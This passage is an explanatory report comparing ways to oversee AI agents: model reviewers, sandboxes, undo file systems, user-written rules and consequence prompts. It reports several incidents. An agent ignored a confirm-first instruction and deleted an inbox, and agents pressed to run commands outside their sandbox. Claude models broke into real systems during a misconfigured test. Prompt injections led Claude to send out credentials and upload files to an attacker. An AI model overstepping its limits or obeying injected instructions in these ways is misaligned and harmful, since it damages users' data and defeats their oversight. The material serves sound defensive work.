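The typical user is a reasonable comparison for choosing a default, because a default mainly affects people who never change it. That comparison is a poor guide for someone who reads every command. A careful person would have to catch more than about 83% of real overreach cases to outperform the March version of auto mode, though the sample is small and the threshold could be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

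Few people know whether they catch dangerous requests as well as the model does. A team that plants fake dangerous requests to test its reviewers should compare the result with auto mode's 89%, because both tests use obvious dangers. A careful reviewer may well do better than the model, but a test with only 20 planted requests is too small to prove it.

The comparison is also based on permission prompts as they work today. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained the combined consequence, so a person who receives a few well-explained prompts might do much better than Anthropic's testers. Kiro's reviewer partly makes this possible by deciding on routine actions itself and asking the user about doubtful ones. The benefit depends on the reviewer recognising when it is unsure, because the user isn't asked about actions that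 it confidently misjudges.

Both companies advise against relying on the reviewer alone. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the mode might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the reviewer had too little information about the environment. AmPermBench later found many such cases. Anthropic now says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

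Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They add that it isn't designed to stop a model deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check anything.

Switching to a model reviewer is probably safer for most users who approve prompts by habit or run in bypass mode, provided they don't also give the agent more access. Users who read prompts carefully have less to gain and should keep approving changes to production systems by hand.

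### Whether a trusted reviewer leads people to grant more

A reviewer can make each action safer by catching some of the harmful ones, but users may respond by letting the agent do more. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A manager at Garner Health says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

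At a miss rate of 17%, switching from bypass mode to auto mode cuts the number of harmful actions that get through by 83%. If a user then gives the agent six times as much similar work, the number returns to about where it started. For someone who used to approve actions carefully, even a small increase in work could add risk.

The same users still don't rely on auto mode for everything. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' code. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. The Garner manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These examples suggest that trust in a reviewer can lead people to let an agent work longer on its own while still checking some actions themselves. But Anthropic selected the examples to promote the feature, so they can't show what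 a typical user does.

There seems to be no public data on whether people also give a reviewed agent more credentials, though doing so could matter more than longer sessions. Suppose the booking company has limited its agent's access to $5,000 and then replaces the inattentive person with the model reviewer. If it trusts the reviewer enough to give the agent access to more than about $39,000, its expected loss will be higher than before the switch. A team that adopts a model reviewer should therefore compare the agent's credentials before the switch with those it has a few months later.

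## Setting limits that do not depend on repeated approval

A model reviewer, like a human one, has to judge each action correctly when it comes up. A team can avoid many of those judgements by restricting in advance what an agent can do, or by making its changes easy to reverse. Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 16 let users restrict which folders, networks or services an agent can use. Fourteen let users write rules in advance, though some of those rules are only instructions to the model.

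### An instruction is not an enforced limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting email from Yue's inbox anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" set of emails before using it on the real inbox, and later called this a "rookie mistake".

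The real inbox was much larger, and Ahmed links the failure to compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation and can lose an instruction. Better instruction-following wouldn't solve this, because the model no longer receives the instruction. Among their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found 28 with lost instructions and 38 in which the model ignored an instruction it still had.

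Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the damage at hundreds of emails, but a conference speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

Yue's instruction could influence what the agent tried to do, but the mail account would still accept a deletion. A connection that could read and label messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox even after the agent lost the instruction. The plain-language rules that developers write in project files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules` have the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues compare relying on them to "asking the agent to promise to behave".

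### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits an agent whether or not the model follows its instructions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries around shell commands in Claude Code. Commands can change files only in the working folder, and their network traffic must pass through a separate program that checks each destination and prompts the user about new ones. Both boundaries are necessary because a command with open network access could send any key it can read to a stranger, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

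Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

A sandbox can protect against harmful instructions that a user passes on unknowingly. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction for Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A model reviewer looks for actions the user didn't want, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to block the outgoing connection or keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

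#### Why people switch them off

Ordinary work often needs something outside the sandbox. For example, package managers write to shared folders. Zhong and colleagues also found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites, builds and access to graphics chips. When a command fails for this reason, many harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox.

In one experiment, Codex tried each command inside its sandbox, hit a restriction, and asked to run the command outside so that it could finish the task. The user sees a reasonable request from a stuck agent, with no indication of what else the command will do. After approving several of these requests, a user may decide that the sandbox is the problem and turn it off. A sandbox poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports.

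A safer response is to add only the folder or website that the task needs, but each addition can still permit more than the user expects. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs Anthropic's servers to run, so its sandbox had them on the approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to an approved server. Anthropic now checks each request's destination and whether it carries the session's own token.

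Mistakes in setting up the boundary can be more serious. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems during what was supposed to be a simulation.

Users quickly notice when a sandbox is too tight, because commands fail and the agent asks to run them outside it. A sandbox that is too loose is harder to notice, because nothing fails and the log shows only permitted connections. A team can look for gaps by running sandboxed commands that try to read a dummy password file, write outside the project and contact an unlisted website. The read may well succeed, because Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project unless the user blocks them. The team should also count how many commands run outside the sandbox each week, since a rising number suggests that people are working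 around it.

### Changes the user can undo

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, because the agent has to be able to change them. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, lets the agent work on those files without altering the originals.

Suppose an agent runs a script that reformats a project's code. YoloFS saves the changed files in a separate store, and the agent sees the project as if the changes had been made. After the script finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the script created, changed or deleted. If the list contains something unexpected, the agent can go back to the previous snapshot and try another way. The agent can't commit changes to the real files, so the user reviews all the remaining changes together at the end and either commits or discards them.

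Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a secret, because it may already have passed the secret on. So YoloFS also has rules for reading files. For example, it can pause a command that tries to open the user's server keys and ask whether to allow it. The rule applies to the file, so it works whether the agent uses `cat` or a Python script.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In one, a tool that was supposed to check the code for errors deleted two files, and the agent reversed the deletion because it seemed odd for such a tool.

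The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, and two commands overwrote settings. The changes were still only staged, so the real files were intact and a user could still have rejected the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one of the 11 tasks, where it inspected the program and asked the user before running it.

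YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way. Codex, which relies on its sandbox, also averaged 0.4.

The results on hidden damage are promising but come from a small test. If the 11 tasks were a random sample, 8 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 94%. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. A program answered the prompts in place of a person, so the study doesn't show whether users would have caught the other three. A user who commits a list of 200 changed files without reading it approves every change at once, including any damage.

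YoloFS can't recall an email or reverse a change to a remote database, but other tools can delay some of these actions in a similar way. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs (which show what a command would do without doing it) and recycle bins. If an agent can only save drafts, the user has to send the message, and a hosting company that waits 48 hours before deleting a database gives the customer time to object.

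A broken undo feature often goes unnoticed until somebody needs it. A team should have the agent delete a test file and a test record, then restore both. The team should also check how long people spend on the final review, because someone who commits a large set of changes within seconds probably hasn't read them.

### Rules written in advance

A fixed rule can settle a decision before the agent starts, but it is less certain that people will write such rules. Yan tested this in August 2026.

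The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's bank transactions.

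Yan compared three designs:

- **Approving each action:** participants allowed or denied all 18.
- **Model review:** a model let 8 actions run and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **Writing rules:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

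| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach that went through | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 120 seconds |
| Writing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60.4%) | 129 seconds |

Yan found that the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared. The gap between rule-writing and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

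The rule-writers put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules prompted them about 199 cases of overreach, and they approved 133 (66.8%). The "never" rules blocked all 31 cases of overreach they covered, but also 11 actions that the task required.

People often chose "ask" even where "never" would have had no downside. Every action involving private information was overreach, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers prohibited such actions, while 23 chose "ask". This was understandable, since they couldn't know in advance what would come up. Some also changed their minds. Participants received 56 prompts about actions they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

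Yan can't explain why the rule-writers approved so many prompts. Actions they had already prohibited were blocked without a prompt, which would tend to raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60.4% of all overreach in this group went through even when the automatic blocks count as refusals. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

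Another weakness is that Yan assigned only the earlier participants to the three designs at random. Later recruits all went to the rule-writing group to bring its numbers up, and they could have differed from the others. The late recruits didn't create the result, because the gap was 25.0 points when Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 people from the randomised stage. But that analysis includes only 16 rule-writers.

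The simulation put nobody's money or files at risk, and some of the overreach may have been welcome. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The difference in approval rates is larger when that call is excluded. People asked to approve each action did so 32.4% of the time, while rule-writers approved 60.7% of the prompts they saw.

The experiment is good evidence that offering people rules doesn't ensure that they set limits. It is weaker evidence about experienced developers or about rules an administrator writes for a whole company. Yan's four categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked a $35 airport ride that the user had requested, whereas a spending cap or a list of approved recipients would allow useful actions.

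#### Rules that don't do what they appear to

A rule in plain language has to be translated into something a computer can enforce. Yan built a separate program that used a model to sort software tools into categories, then simulated a user prohibiting one category at a time. Sorting errors let through 14% of the tools each rule should have stopped.

The surrounding product can also weaken a rule. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for user permissions and tested five commercial agents. They looked for systems that require little effort from the user, define rules precisely, and enforce them without depending on a model's judgement. None of the proposals fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

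The commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent approval prompts and a model reviewer they could barely control. When tested in May and June 2026, Claude's chat app created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval" for that permission. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an existing session. Both products may have changed since.

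Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling in control, so a user's confidence is weak evidence that the rules work. Counting the "ask" rules is a better check, because each one only leads to another approval prompt. The user can then request a harmless action that a "never" rule forbids and confirm that it fails.

### Fewer prompts, with better information

A person still has to make some decisions, such as whether a message to a customer is appropriate. A product can show fewer prompts for these decisions by combining the approvals for a whole plan into one, or make each prompt more useful by stating what the action will do.

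#### Approving a plan

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four forms of oversight. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through plans, but people weren't correspondingly better at stepping in once a problem appeared. A plan therefore seems most useful for correcting a misunderstanding before work starts.

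Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) explains that agents can make mistakes both when turning a goal into a plan and when carrying out the plan. Suppose a user approves the plan "move last year's invoices to the archive, then delete the duplicates". Even though the plan is sensible, the agent may enter the wrong folder name in the delete command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves only the general plan cannot catch that error.

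*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) warns that users may overlook a wrong step in a plan if it sounds convincing. An agent may also depart from the plan it was given, as *From Plan to Action* (2026) documents for coding agents. A harness can limit such departures by comparing each action with the approved plan and stopping the agent when it tries to use a folder or service that the plan doesn't mention.

An agent can also pause for checks during the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used a model of how people find and fix errors to decide where an agent should pause. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time because users could catch an error before the agent built on it. The agent has to pause before any irreversible action, such as sending money, because the user can't prevent the action afterwards.

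#### Stating the consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested four designs, including the conventional prompt and the consequence prompt. Their 80 volunteers, 20 for each design, made 960 decisions in all.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
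| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best prompt showed the user's original restriction, such as "summary totals only", and the exact file and recipient. It then showed that the file contained raw invoice rows and that approval would send them to the auditor. The reviewer could open the records supporting this information.

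Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Organising those facts around the consequence was associated with a further drop from 32.5% to 24.2%, but this further drop could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points in favour of the consequence prompt, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

The design didn't help when a violation depended on several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data moved through several files. Reviewers also became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests as the prompts grew more detailed.

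The study used written scenarios in which the consequence statements were correct. A real product would need software to track where each file's contents came from, and a confident but wrong statement could mislead the reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. When they also let it block actions directly, the runs that ended in a harmful effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. Where software can recognise a violation, blocking it may therefore be better than describing it to a person.

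Consequence prompts take about twice as long to answer as ordinary ones, so they are practical only if they are rare. At 33.2 seconds each, the roughly 60 prompts that Kiro's reviewer left per 10,000 actions would take 33 minutes to answer, compared with about seven hours for ordinary prompts at Kiro's earlier rate. Even when prompts are rare, people may stop reading them if nearly every request is harmless, so a team should keep testing reviewers with planted requests. It can also check whether reviewers ever open the supporting records.

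### Matching the control to the action

An agent's actions differ too much for one setting to suit them all. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends basing the oversight of each kind of action on its impact, with logs and later checks for low-risk steps and explicit approval for serious ones.

The most important consideration is whether the damage can be reversed, followed by who would suffer it. A developer can reasonably risk a personal project, but customers whose records are in a database haven't agreed to that risk. Actions that affect other people therefore need stricter controls, even when the potential harm to the user is small.

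The table below gives a starting point for a team whose agent holds only the credentials its work requires. It includes a second control because each main control can fail. For example, a model reviewer misses some dangerous actions, and a person may approve one by mistake. A team that can't provide the main control for a row should withhold that row's permission until it can.

| Action | Stakes | Who is affected | Main control | Second control |
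|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing project files and running tests | Low, if a separate copy exists | The user | Sandbox | Undo |
| Deleting or rewriting many files | Medium | The user or team | Undo, with a review before the changes become final | Sandbox |
| Installing software or contacting a new website | Medium, because data could leak | The user or team | Sandbox with a list of approved sites | Model reviewer |
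| Changing a shared code branch or test system | Medium | Colleagues | Model reviewer | Undo |
| Making small, returnable purchases | Low, up to the cap | The user | Fixed rule that caps total spending | Model reviewer |
| Making a large or non-refundable purchase | High | The user | Careful human review of the final order | Fixed rule that caps the amount |
| Sending a message or publishing a post | Medium to high, because others may read it at once | Recipients and anyone it mentions | Careful human review of a draft | Fixed rule that limits recipients |
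| Reading passwords, private messages or bank records the task doesn't need | High and irreversible | The user and their contacts | Fixed rule: never | Sandbox that blocks those files |
| Creating credentials or widening the agent's own access | High | Everyone who relies on the system | Fixed rule: never | Careful human review if a person makes the change |
| Changing a live database or deploying to customers | High | Customers and the public | Careful human review, with the consequences stated | Undo, through a tested backup the agent can't delete |
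| Deleting a live database or its backups | Very high | Customers and the public | Fixed rule: never | Undo, through a deletion delay |
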